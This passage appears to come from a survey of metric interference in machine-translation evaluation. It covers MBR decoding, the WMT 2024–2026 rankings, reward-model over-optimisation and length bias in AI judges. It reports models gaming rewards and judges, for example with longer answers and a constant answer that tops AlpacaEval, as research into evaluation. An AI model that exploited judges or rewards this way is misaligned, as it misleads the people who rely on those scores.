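| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
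| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 86.82 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

MBR with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimated what such differences normally mean by comparing metric scores with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of systems. Human raters agreed with the metric's ranking about 90% of the time when two systems differed by 0.94 points in COMET or 3.05 in chrF. Read in the usual way, the rise in COMET is strong evidence that the translations improved, and the fall in chrF is strong evidence that they got worse.

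At least one of these readings must be wrong. The COMET threshold assumes that COMET was not used to choose the outputs. The chrF threshold is an average over many languages, and Kocmi and colleagues found that chrF behaved differently for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They also advise against using word-overlap metrics to compare unrelated systems. A difference of 2 BLEU points was about 90% reliable between versions of one system, but barely better than chance between systems from different teams.

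Reporting a third metric would not have settled the matter, because CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all improved under MBR with COMET, while BLEURT fell slightly. English–Chinese was the most extreme of the four directions. In the other three, MBR with COMET lowered chrF by only about one point and improved every learned metric. Results were similar with 50 candidates and with a model ten times larger.

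### A third of the segments caused the disagreement

Average scores don't show where the metrics diverge, so Pombal and colleagues compared the change in COMET with the change in chrF for each English–Chinese segment. They first tested an improvement that involved no metric, replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion one and using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments.

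They then compared MBR with COMET against greedy decoding from the smaller model. COMET and chrF still agreed on about 63% of segments, but on about 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. The trend line through all segments shows a gain of almost 2 COMET points where chrF did not change.

The same shift appeared, but more weakly, when BLEURT was used to select the outputs. Average COMET fell by only 0.16 points in that experiment, while chrF fell by more than four. COMET was therefore higher than its usual relation to chrF would suggest, even though it was not used in the selection. Pombal and colleagues conclude that interference also inflates related metrics.

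This comparison alone cannot show which metric is at fault. Pombal and colleagues accept that word-overlap metrics may be biased against outputs chosen by a learned metric, so they repeated the analysis with human scores from the 2024 WMT competition. They compared GPT-4 and the larger Tower model, which used COMET-based MBR, each against the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. Tower's COMET scores were again inflated, this time relative to human ratings. This test is less controlled because GPT-4 and Tower differ in more than their decoding method, but it shows that a bias in chrF alone cannot explain the result. The human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues supports this finding, because raters judged some selected translations significantly worse than greedy output although other learned metrics scored them higher.

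Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges when they ran MBR on Chinese–English translation using Prometheus 2, an open language model built for grading text, and InstructScore, which explains its scores.

| Chinese–English output | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
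| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge gave its highest score to the outputs it had selected, and a slightly better score than before to those selected by the other judge. COMET and chrF fell in both cases. A developer who selected with one judge and evaluated with the other would have seen a small gain and missed the drop in COMET and chrF.

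### Correcting the inflated score

Since the distortion appears in how a metric's scores relate to other scores, Pombal and colleagues tried to undo it. Their method, MINTADJUST, estimates what the optimised metric would normally give to a translation with the same scores on other metrics:

1. Take translations of the test set from a system that did not use the metric, such as the same model with greedy decoding.
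2. Score them with the optimised metric and with several others.
3. Train a regression model to predict the optimised metric's score from the other scores.
4. Apply this model to the outputs under suspicion, and use its prediction instead of the actual score.

As an invented example, suppose MBR selects a translation with a COMET score of 90. If greedy translations with similar chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores usually have a COMET score of 87, the adjusted score is about 87. The method needs no human ratings. The regression model is a random forest that averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees.

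The test used 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, where Tower-v2 had used COMET for MBR and ranked higher on automatic metrics than with human raters. For each language pair, the team trained the model on Tower's greedy translations. They measured success by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently people and a metric rank two systems. If p is the p-value for the claim that one system is better, the accuracy for that pair is

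1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

For example, the accuracy is 0.72 if the p-value is 0.02 from the human scores and 0.30 from the metric. The table gives averages over pairs of systems that include Tower. The right-hand column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were strong systems at the time. AutoRank is a version of the WMT organisers' method, which averages rescaled scores from several metrics.

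| Metric | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (used for MBR) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

COMET was more accurate than any of the single metrics that could have replaced it, even though Tower had optimised for it. Switching to a different metric, as is usually advised, would have made this evaluation slightly worse. The MINTADJUST correction improved on COMET by only 0.0001 over all pairs and 0.007 among the strong systems.

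The averages also hide failures on individual language pairs. For English–Ukrainian, MINTADJUST reached 0.715, compared with 0.814 for uncorrected COMET and 0.827 for the three other learned metrics. For English–Japanese, it improved on COMET, from 0.548 to 0.602, but chrF reached 0.766. chrF was by far the worst metric on average, but it was the most accurate in four of the 11 language pairs.

The choice of input metrics also mattered. Accuracy dropped to between 0.60 and 0.65 with only word-overlap metrics as inputs, and rose to 0.866 with only reference-based metrics as inputs and training data from all the other systems. The 0.866 figure is the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy on new data.

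MINTADJUST requires the evaluator to know which metric a system used and to have translations from a system that did not use it. It also cannot correct an error that affects all its inputs. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the input scores are somewhat inflated, and rely on a varied set of metrics to reduce the bias.

### What makes a second metric independent enough?

A second metric is useful if it detects the mistakes that the first one rewards. Whether it does depends on its training data, its architecture, whether it uses the source, and the types of error it is sensitive to.

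Most learned metrics are trained on similar data, which gives them similar gaps. A different name or maker doesn't guarantee independence. For example, *Quality-Aware Translation Models* describes MetricX as an extension of BLEURT. In tests by Liu and colleagues, XCOMET and MetricX both overrated translations into the wrong language, even though they come from different makers.

Similar architectures can also produce similar errors, but the correlation between two metrics is a poor way to detect them. On English–Chinese, COMET had a correlation of 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with CometKiwi. CometKiwi therefore looks the most independent of COMET, but when COMET selected the outputs, CometKiwi scores rose along with COMET scores, while chrF scores fell sharply. COMET and chrF probably correlate partly because both compare the output with the same reference, which does not mean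 they have the same weaknesses. A more informative test is to score deliberately faulty translations with both metrics and see whether they overrate the same ones.

Using the source text in the second metric matters most when the first metric doesn't use it. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR with such a first metric can favour a fluent mistake that many candidates share. A second metric that uses the source may detect the change in meaning. If the first metric was QE, a reference-based metric adds the most new information, because it uses a human translation that played no part in the selection.

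Even so, a reference does not protect against every fault. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. They evaluated the results with four learned metrics that use references (COMET, xCOMET, MetricX and Remedy), as well as with BLEU and chrF.

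For English–Japanese, human ratings rose along with the learned metrics. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments with ESA, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 44.7 with one candidate to 67.4 with 1,024. This was higher than the 14-billion-parameter model's score of 60.2 with one candidate. On BLEU and chrF, however, smaller models never overtook larger ones. A developer who relied on those two metrics would have missed most of the improvement.

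For English–Icelandic, the learned metrics were wrong. Their scores all rose as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU and chrF fell considerably for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations had drifted into Chinese. In one example, the first candidate was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi, while the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. This fault was easy for chrF to detect because Chinese text shares hardly any characters with an Icelandic reference.

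The best second metric depends on the mistakes a system is likely to make. Word-overlap metrics help detect output that is unrelated or in the wrong language, but learned metrics are better at recognising good rewordings. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) adds that metrics can lean towards either adequacy or fluency, and that past a certain point a translation system can gain on one only by losing on the other. If the first metric favours fluency, the second should put more weight on meaning.

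Pombal and colleagues suggest that competition organisers could use some metrics for development and hold out others for evaluation. They concede that a clean division is rarely possible, because optimising for one metric also raises others. When a learned metric rises and word overlap falls, someone has to read the translations. The segments where the metrics disagree are a good place to start, along with a random sample of the rest to catch faults that both metrics miss.

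## Have optimised metrics misled the main translation competition?

Many teams in WMT's main translation competition optimise for metrics. The organisers score every entry automatically and have human raters assess the leading ones, which allows a comparison of the two rankings. In both 2024 and 2025, a system that had used metrics in training or to select its outputs dominated the automatic ranking but did less well with human raters. Both were still good systems, and metric optimisation explains only part of the disagreement between the rankings.

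### The warning in 2024

The 2024 competition had 28 participants and covered 11 language pairs. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11. In the human evaluation it won 8, counting ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model that the organisers had added for comparison, won 9.

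According to the organisers, this probably happened because the automatic ranking used COMET, which Unbabel had also used in its MBR decoding. Their explanation is consistent with the inflated COMET scores that Pombal and colleagues later found. The damage was small, since the system that led the automatic ranking was also the best entry from any participating team.

### How AUTORANK combined five scores

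For 2025, the organisers used a wider range of metrics and combined them into a single number called AUTORANK. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe its components:

- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, two learned metrics that compare the output with a reference
- CometKiwi-XL, a QE metric
- GPT-4.1 and Command A, two language models acting as AI judges, with a GEMBA prompt and no reference

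The organisers expected these methods to compensate for one another's weaknesses. A poor reference distorts the scores of the first two but not the others, and the judges' prompt names the target language so that they can catch fluent output in the wrong language. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that these metrics work, AUTORANK used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.

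The five scores have different scales. For each metric, the organisers therefore converted a system's average score x into

z = (x − median) / (maximum − 25th percentile)

where the median, maximum and percentile are those of all systems in that language pair. Using the 25th percentile instead of the minimum prevents one very weak system from squeezing all the others together. They then averaged the z values with equal weights and stretched the averages onto a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst of N systems.

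*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives the individual scores, so readers can repeat the calculation for English into Egyptian Arabic, which had 37 systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters built on Tencent's Hunyuan, had the top CometKiwi score, 0.658. The median was 0.552 and the 25th percentile was 0.526. Its z value is its distance above the median (0.106) divided by the gap between the top score and the 25th percentile (0.132), or 0.80. The same steps give the other values.

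| Metric, English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| CometKiwi | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| MetricX | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Command A as judge | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The weakest system averaged −1.68. Gemini's AUTORANK is therefore 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.32)/(0.62 + 1.68), or about 5.7, close to the published 5.6. Both AI judges scored Gemini higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the three learned metrics outweighed them in the average and put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

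Such disagreements were common. Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems on each paragraph by each metric and divided the rankings into tenths. In 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths apart. Averaging the metrics hides these disagreements, and the average is unreliable if the metrics that influence it most are unreliable.

### Where the automatic leader finished with human raters

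Human raters assessed systems in 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AUTORANK in every pair except English–Bhojpuri, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the raters. Excluding human translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top cluster (systems that the ratings could not clearly separate) in 14 pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was in three (Czech–Ukrainian, English–Italian and English–Korean).

The table shows nine of the pairs. Human scores run from 0 to 100, except for Korean, where they are MQM penalties written as negative numbers. A higher human score is better on both scales, but a lower AUTORANK is better. In the last column, the human translation counts as a competitor, and a range means that the ratings did not clearly separate neighbouring systems.

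| Language pair | AUTORANK, Shy | AUTORANK, Gemini | Human score, Shy | Human score, Gemini | Human rank, Shy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | 1.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.7 | 1–3 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
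| English–Maasai | 1.0 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on AUTORANK in 15 language pairs. By average human score, its median rank among the machine systems in those pairs was fourth, and it came first only in English–Korean. A team that chose its translation system by AUTORANK would usually have got a good one but rarely the best, and for Egyptian Arabic it would have got one whose translations raters considered almost worthless.

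Fourth place is still impressive for a small model competing with the largest commercial ones. WMT's constrained track is for systems with at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in this track overall and won 10 language pairs.

A second evaluation of English–Serbian supports the view that Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality was real. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions, marking both errors and unusually natural, idiomatic passages. When both were taken into account, the best three versions were Gemini, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation. The sample was small and there was only one annotator, but the evaluation used no automatic metric.

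### Did training on related metrics cause the gap?

Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge based on DeepSeek V3 as rewards in reinforcement learning. AUTORANK used a smaller XCOMET model and two other GEMBA judges, so three of its five components were closely related to the system's rewards. This is metric interference, even though none of the models was identical. The organisers had included the GEMBA judges partly to reduce the bias towards systems that select their outputs with a metric, but some entrants had used a GEMBA judge directly as a reward model.

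The detailed scores support this suspicion. For English–Czech, Shy-hunyuan-MT beat the second-best system on XCOMET by 0.031 points, about the same as the gap between second and seventh place. Its leads on CometKiwi and MetricX were smaller relative to the same gap on those metrics, and both AI judges scored Gemini slightly higher. Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead was therefore clearest on the metric most closely related to one of its rewards. The GEMBA reward did not produce a similar lead with the GEMBA judges, perhaps because the judges used different language models from the reward.

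Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the metrics made independent random errors in each language pair, different systems would benefit in different pairs. An error that favours one system in 15 pairs must be connected with something that system does consistently.

Other entries showed similar shifts, and Kocmi and colleagues note that at least some of them had also used metrics in training or selection. Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system, used both MBR and QE. In the English–Czech results below, it had almost the same AUTORANK as Command A and Claude 4, which the organisers had prompted without tuning for the competition.

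| English–Czech system | XCOMET | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | AUTORANK | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | 69.9 | 8.8 | 66.1 |
| Command A | 0.524 | 0.609 | 82.5 | 8.8 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 0.606 | 83.0 | 9.0 | 79.6 |

Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score of all the systems, but raters scored it 10 to 13 points below the other two. The AI judge also scored it below those two, but the learned metrics scored it above them.

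Systems that used metrics were not always overrated. Human raters ranked Algharb, which also used MBR and QE, first for English–Chinese, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, although several systems had a better AUTORANK. The judges were also sometimes wrong. For English–Czech, both judges, one of which was GPT-4.1 itself, scored GPT-4.1's translations slightly above Shy-hunyuan-MT's, but human raters preferred Shy-hunyuan-MT's by 6 points.

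Several other explanations could account for part of the gap. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* points out that researchers usually establish the reliability of metrics on single sentences, whereas AUTORANK scored whole paragraphs without the rest of the document. This could favour a system that translated each paragraph in isolation. In the speech domain, the metrics relied on an automatic transcript, so a system that correctly worked out what the speaker said could lose points where the transcript was wrong. These faults would affect many entries, and there is no particular reason why they would put the same entry first almost everywhere.

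The metrics may also be less accurate for some languages. When translating from English, Shy-hunyuan-MT trailed Gemini by 14 points in Icelandic and 8 in Estonian, but by only 1 or 2 in Czech, Ukrainian and Serbian. Command A was not optimised for Icelandic, Estonian or Serbian, and it scored the human Icelandic translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although raters put that translation first by a wide margin. Weak metrics leave more room for over-optimisation, so poor language coverage and training on metrics could have combined to widen the gaps in Icelandic and Estonian.

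Shy-hunyuan-MT also came first for Maasai, where AUTORANK consisted only of chrF++, and raters still preferred other systems. Its lead there therefore cannot come from sharing XCOMET or an AI judge with the ranking. No system reached 10 points out of 100, and many translations were in Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. A high rank for Maasai is therefore little evidence that a system's translations are usable.

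The human ranking is not a perfect standard. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different rating protocols ranked the same systems differently, and raters also disagree. Gemini's first place may be partly due to its reasoning mode, which the organisers left on for Gemini but turned off for one of its competitors. These factors could change the order of systems with similar scores, but they hardly explain a 14-point difference in Icelandic. Interference is the best explanation for Shy-hunyuan-MT's consistent lead in the automatic ranking. The results don't show how much of the lead it caused, because nobody entered an otherwise identical version of the system trained without metric rewards.

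### One model before and after tuning

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two versions of Command A, Cohere's 111-billion-parameter language model. The organisers prompted the standard model. The other version, entered as CommandA-WMT, was tuned on preferences between translations and also used MBR decoding, reasoning and synthetic training data. Raters assessed both in eight language pairs. The arrows in the table run from the standard model to the tuned entry.

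| Language pair | AUTORANK | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 → 6.4 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

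AUTORANK improved in every language pair. The human score rose in six, although the gains in Italian, Korean and Maasai were small. It fell slightly for Czech–German and by more than half for Egyptian Arabic. Too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of MBR or any other step. A better AUTORANK often came with better translations, but it did not reveal the large drop in quality for Egyptian Arabic.

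### The Egyptian Arabic failure

Egyptian Arabic, the spoken variety of Egypt, differs considerably from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The organisers asked for Egyptian but observed that systems tended to write Standard Arabic instead. They point out that QE metrics would probably miss this, because they usually receive no information about the target language. Liu and colleagues tested a more extreme case of the same fault, translations in the wrong language, and xCOMET and MetricX overrated them.

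Half of the 18 machine systems that people assessed scored below 4 out of 100. They included CommandR7B, AyaExpanse-8B and the online service ONLINE-B, which the organisers had added and nobody had tuned for the competition. Shy-hunyuan-MT's 3.2 was therefore typical of a large group, and a system could score that low without being trained on metrics. The metrics would have misjudged Standard Arabic even if nobody had optimised for them.

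The individual metrics differed greatly in how well they handled this problem. Shy-hunyuan-MT and Yolu shared the top CometKiwi score, but their human scores were 3.2 and 1.4. GPT-4.1, the machine system that human raters scored highest (77.0), was below the median on CometKiwi. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its top five systems were the same as the human raters' top five, in a different order. It was told which language to expect, though its own translations were among those it judged. It still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, only about 10 points below Gemini, while the gap in human scores was 57 points.

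Optimisation can still worsen errors that a metric misses. If a reward does not distinguish between dialects, training on it does nothing to preserve Egyptian Arabic and may move a system towards Standard Arabic, which is more common in its data. Command A's fall from 74.0 to 34.6 would fit this explanation, but the published results do not show which of the changes caused the fall or how much of it came from dialect.

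### Metrics also decided what people saw

AUTORANK also affected the human ranking, because the organisers could not afford to have people rate every entry. They first selected the eight best constrained systems by AUTORANK, then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18 for each language pair. A system that was not selected kept its automatic rank as its official result. Another 15 language pairs had no human evaluation. Optimising for the metrics could therefore win a team a place in the human evaluation, or a better official result if people did not rate its system.

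IRB-MT shows that this procedure could miss systems that raters like. Its team prompted a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model without training it further. For Egyptian Arabic, it ranked 22nd of 37 in the preliminary automatic ranking and reached the raters only because eight places were reserved for constrained systems. The raters gave it 51.9 points, a higher score than they gave 12 of the other 17 machine systems. Larger models such as Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick were close to IRB-MT on AUTORANK but had no reserved place, so we don't know whether raters would have liked them too.

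The human results can correct the order of the selected systems, but they cannot recover a good system that the metrics excluded. They also likely understate the disagreement between people and metrics, because human raters are least likely to see the systems that the metrics underrated.

### The change of procedure in 2026

For 2026, WMT stopped using automatic scores to remove weaker entries. The organisers planned to have people assess every team's main submission except obviously broken outliers. Their new method, dynamic sampling, adjusts which translations people rate as results come in, and raters compare competing translations directly. Machine Translate's conference programme lists the organisers' report as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

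The available results concern the metrics more than individual entrants. *Hy-MT3* reproduces figures from the 2026 evaluation task for eight translation directions. The figures include soft pairwise accuracy, which measures agreement with human raters and has a perfect score of 1. Pombal and colleagues also used this measure.

| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 |
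| chrF | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 |
| COMET | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 |

The learned metrics did worse than simple word overlap, although AI judges did better than both. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used one of the learned metrics, XCOMET-XXL, as a reward a year earlier. If many entrants in 2026 also trained on learned metrics or used them to select outputs, inflated scores would lower these metrics' accuracy in this way. But the references came from machine output, which could also have helped the overlap metrics, chrF and spBLEU. The two COMET metrics date from 2022, so they may also have struggled with longer texts and newer systems.

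These figures are therefore compatible with a continued gap, but they do not show whether another metric-trained system led the automatic ranking and then fell in the human one. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with an AI-based method and put the systems Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT 5.5 near the top. Human corrections of machine output had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper had no human ratings for comparison, and it leaves open whether the corrected texts were that much better or the method favoured their style.

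Entrants still use automatic selection. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that generates candidate translations one after another and then compares them in a round-robin vote. The paper reports that this method agrees with human judgements much better than standard selection by metric does.

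## Do reward models and AI judges fail in the same way?

Reward models and AI judges score chatbot answers, summaries and computer programs as well as translations. Optimising for their scores leads to much the same pattern. Score and quality rise together at first, then the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. But the typical faults are different. Models trained on these scores tend to write longer answers that cover everything on the judge's checklist but contain more errors. Unit tests, which check a program by running it, are harder to exploit but still reward some wrong solutions.

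### Two fields that seldom cite each other

If metrics and reward models do the same job, as Gehrmann argues, researchers in each field should be reading the other's work. To check, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works those papers cited for words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models, while 15% to 20% of those in metrics papers were to other work on metrics. Keywords are a crude way of sorting papers, but smaller samples gave similar results.

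Two small experiments suggest that this separation has a drawback. One was the translation test in which an old QE metric outperformed much larger language models on translations from English into Chinese but did worse than them in the opposite direction. The results for German also depended on direction. The metric picked the better translation from English into German 68% of the time, against 69% for the best language model, but from German into English it did so only 59% of the time, against 71%.

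The other experiment tested AI judges on a benchmark built for metrics. Gehrmann gave several language models the same instructions as the human annotators and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its article. A metric trained on ratings from the same dataset did better than all of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Those two models agreed on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. The two models probably rely on similar features, so using one to check the other would miss many of their errors. The metric may have had an unfair advantage, since it could learn these annotators' quirks.

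The comparison between metrics and reward models has limits. A metric should have a clear public definition so that its scores mean the same thing in different organisations, but a reward model also reflects its developer's policies. Two companies' reward models can therefore score the same response differently without either being faulty, and a public benchmark cannot rank them fairly. Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but not use metrics and reward models in place of each other, because of Goodhart's law.

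### Human preference rose and then fell

The 2022 over-optimisation curves used a large reward model in place of human raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already found the same rise and fall with human judges. The OpenAI team trained a reward model on raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used it for reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty.

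Moderate optimisation against the reward model worked well. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against an early version of their reward model by training a series of models with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted more gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. By a KL divergence of 250, the summaries were long, poorly written and full of odd quirks, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

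The team compared reward models and ROUGE as optimisation targets by using each to select the best of up to 2,048 candidates. With ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. Agreement rates on pairs of summaries from the same system help explain why. In the table, 50% is the rate expected by chance, and both systems have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Agreement with a human rater | Summaries from the imitation-trained model | Summaries from the model trained on human preferences |
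|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Summary length | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The improved summaries were probably harder to tell apart, since raters also agreed less with one another. The reward model still agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did, while ROUGE did no better than chance. A learned reward was therefore a much better target than word overlap, and developers could optimise for it longer before quality fell.

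The reward model had weaknesses of its own, however. The team asked people to make small improvements to summaries and checked whether the reward model preferred the new version. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model and a second group of people each preferred it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it about 76% of the time and the reward model less than two-thirds of the time. The larger reward model also scored a post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Translation metrics later turned out to overrate doubled text too, but because of the input format.

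### How longer answers win

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so preferring it is not always a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much of their gain came from length. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choice from the two systems being compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to predict the choice between summaries of equal length. The predicted preference for their systems' summaries over human-written ones was about five percentage points lower, but the largest system still won about 65% of the time.

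The effect was much larger for AI judges. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that gives a chatbot 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. The chatbot's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the bias by asking the same chatbots to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible.

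| Chatbot | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

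One extra sentence in the prompt raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above GPT-4's standard score. The corrected columns come from a regression that resembles the one used for summaries:

P(win) = logistic(a + b × tanh(ΔL/s) + c)

Here a is the difference in quality between the chatbot and the baseline, and c adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and b is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. To correct a score, the researchers fit the formula to the judge's decisions and then set ΔL to zero.

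If a + c is −0.4, b is 1, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The sum is then 0.36, which gives a predicted 59% chance of winning. Without the length term the chance is 40%, so this chatbot leads because its answers are longer.

The correction brought the benchmark's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 chatbots compared, the increase could be chance (p = 0.07). GPT-4 rose 20 places, while open models trained on preferences fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

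The correction may lack the data it needs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, a 2024 paper on training from preferences, points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if a chatbot produces both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval does not check. Other biases remain. The research that Gehrmann surveys found that reward models can favour confident wording, that judges can give style more weight than content, and that answer order can affect the result. A developer would have to identify and correct each one separately.

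Deliberate manipulation is harder still to correct for. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program giving the same uninformative answer to every question could top judge-based leaderboards, with a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The close match with Chatbot Arena had been established on chatbots that gave real answers, so it did not guarantee reliable scores when an entrant targeted the judge, as in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

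### Written rubrics as rewards

By 2026, many developers were training models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for naming common causes and 2 for clear language. A clear answer that advises calling an ambulance but names no common causes would get 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect than a single overall rating, but the judge can misapply them, and they can omit something important.

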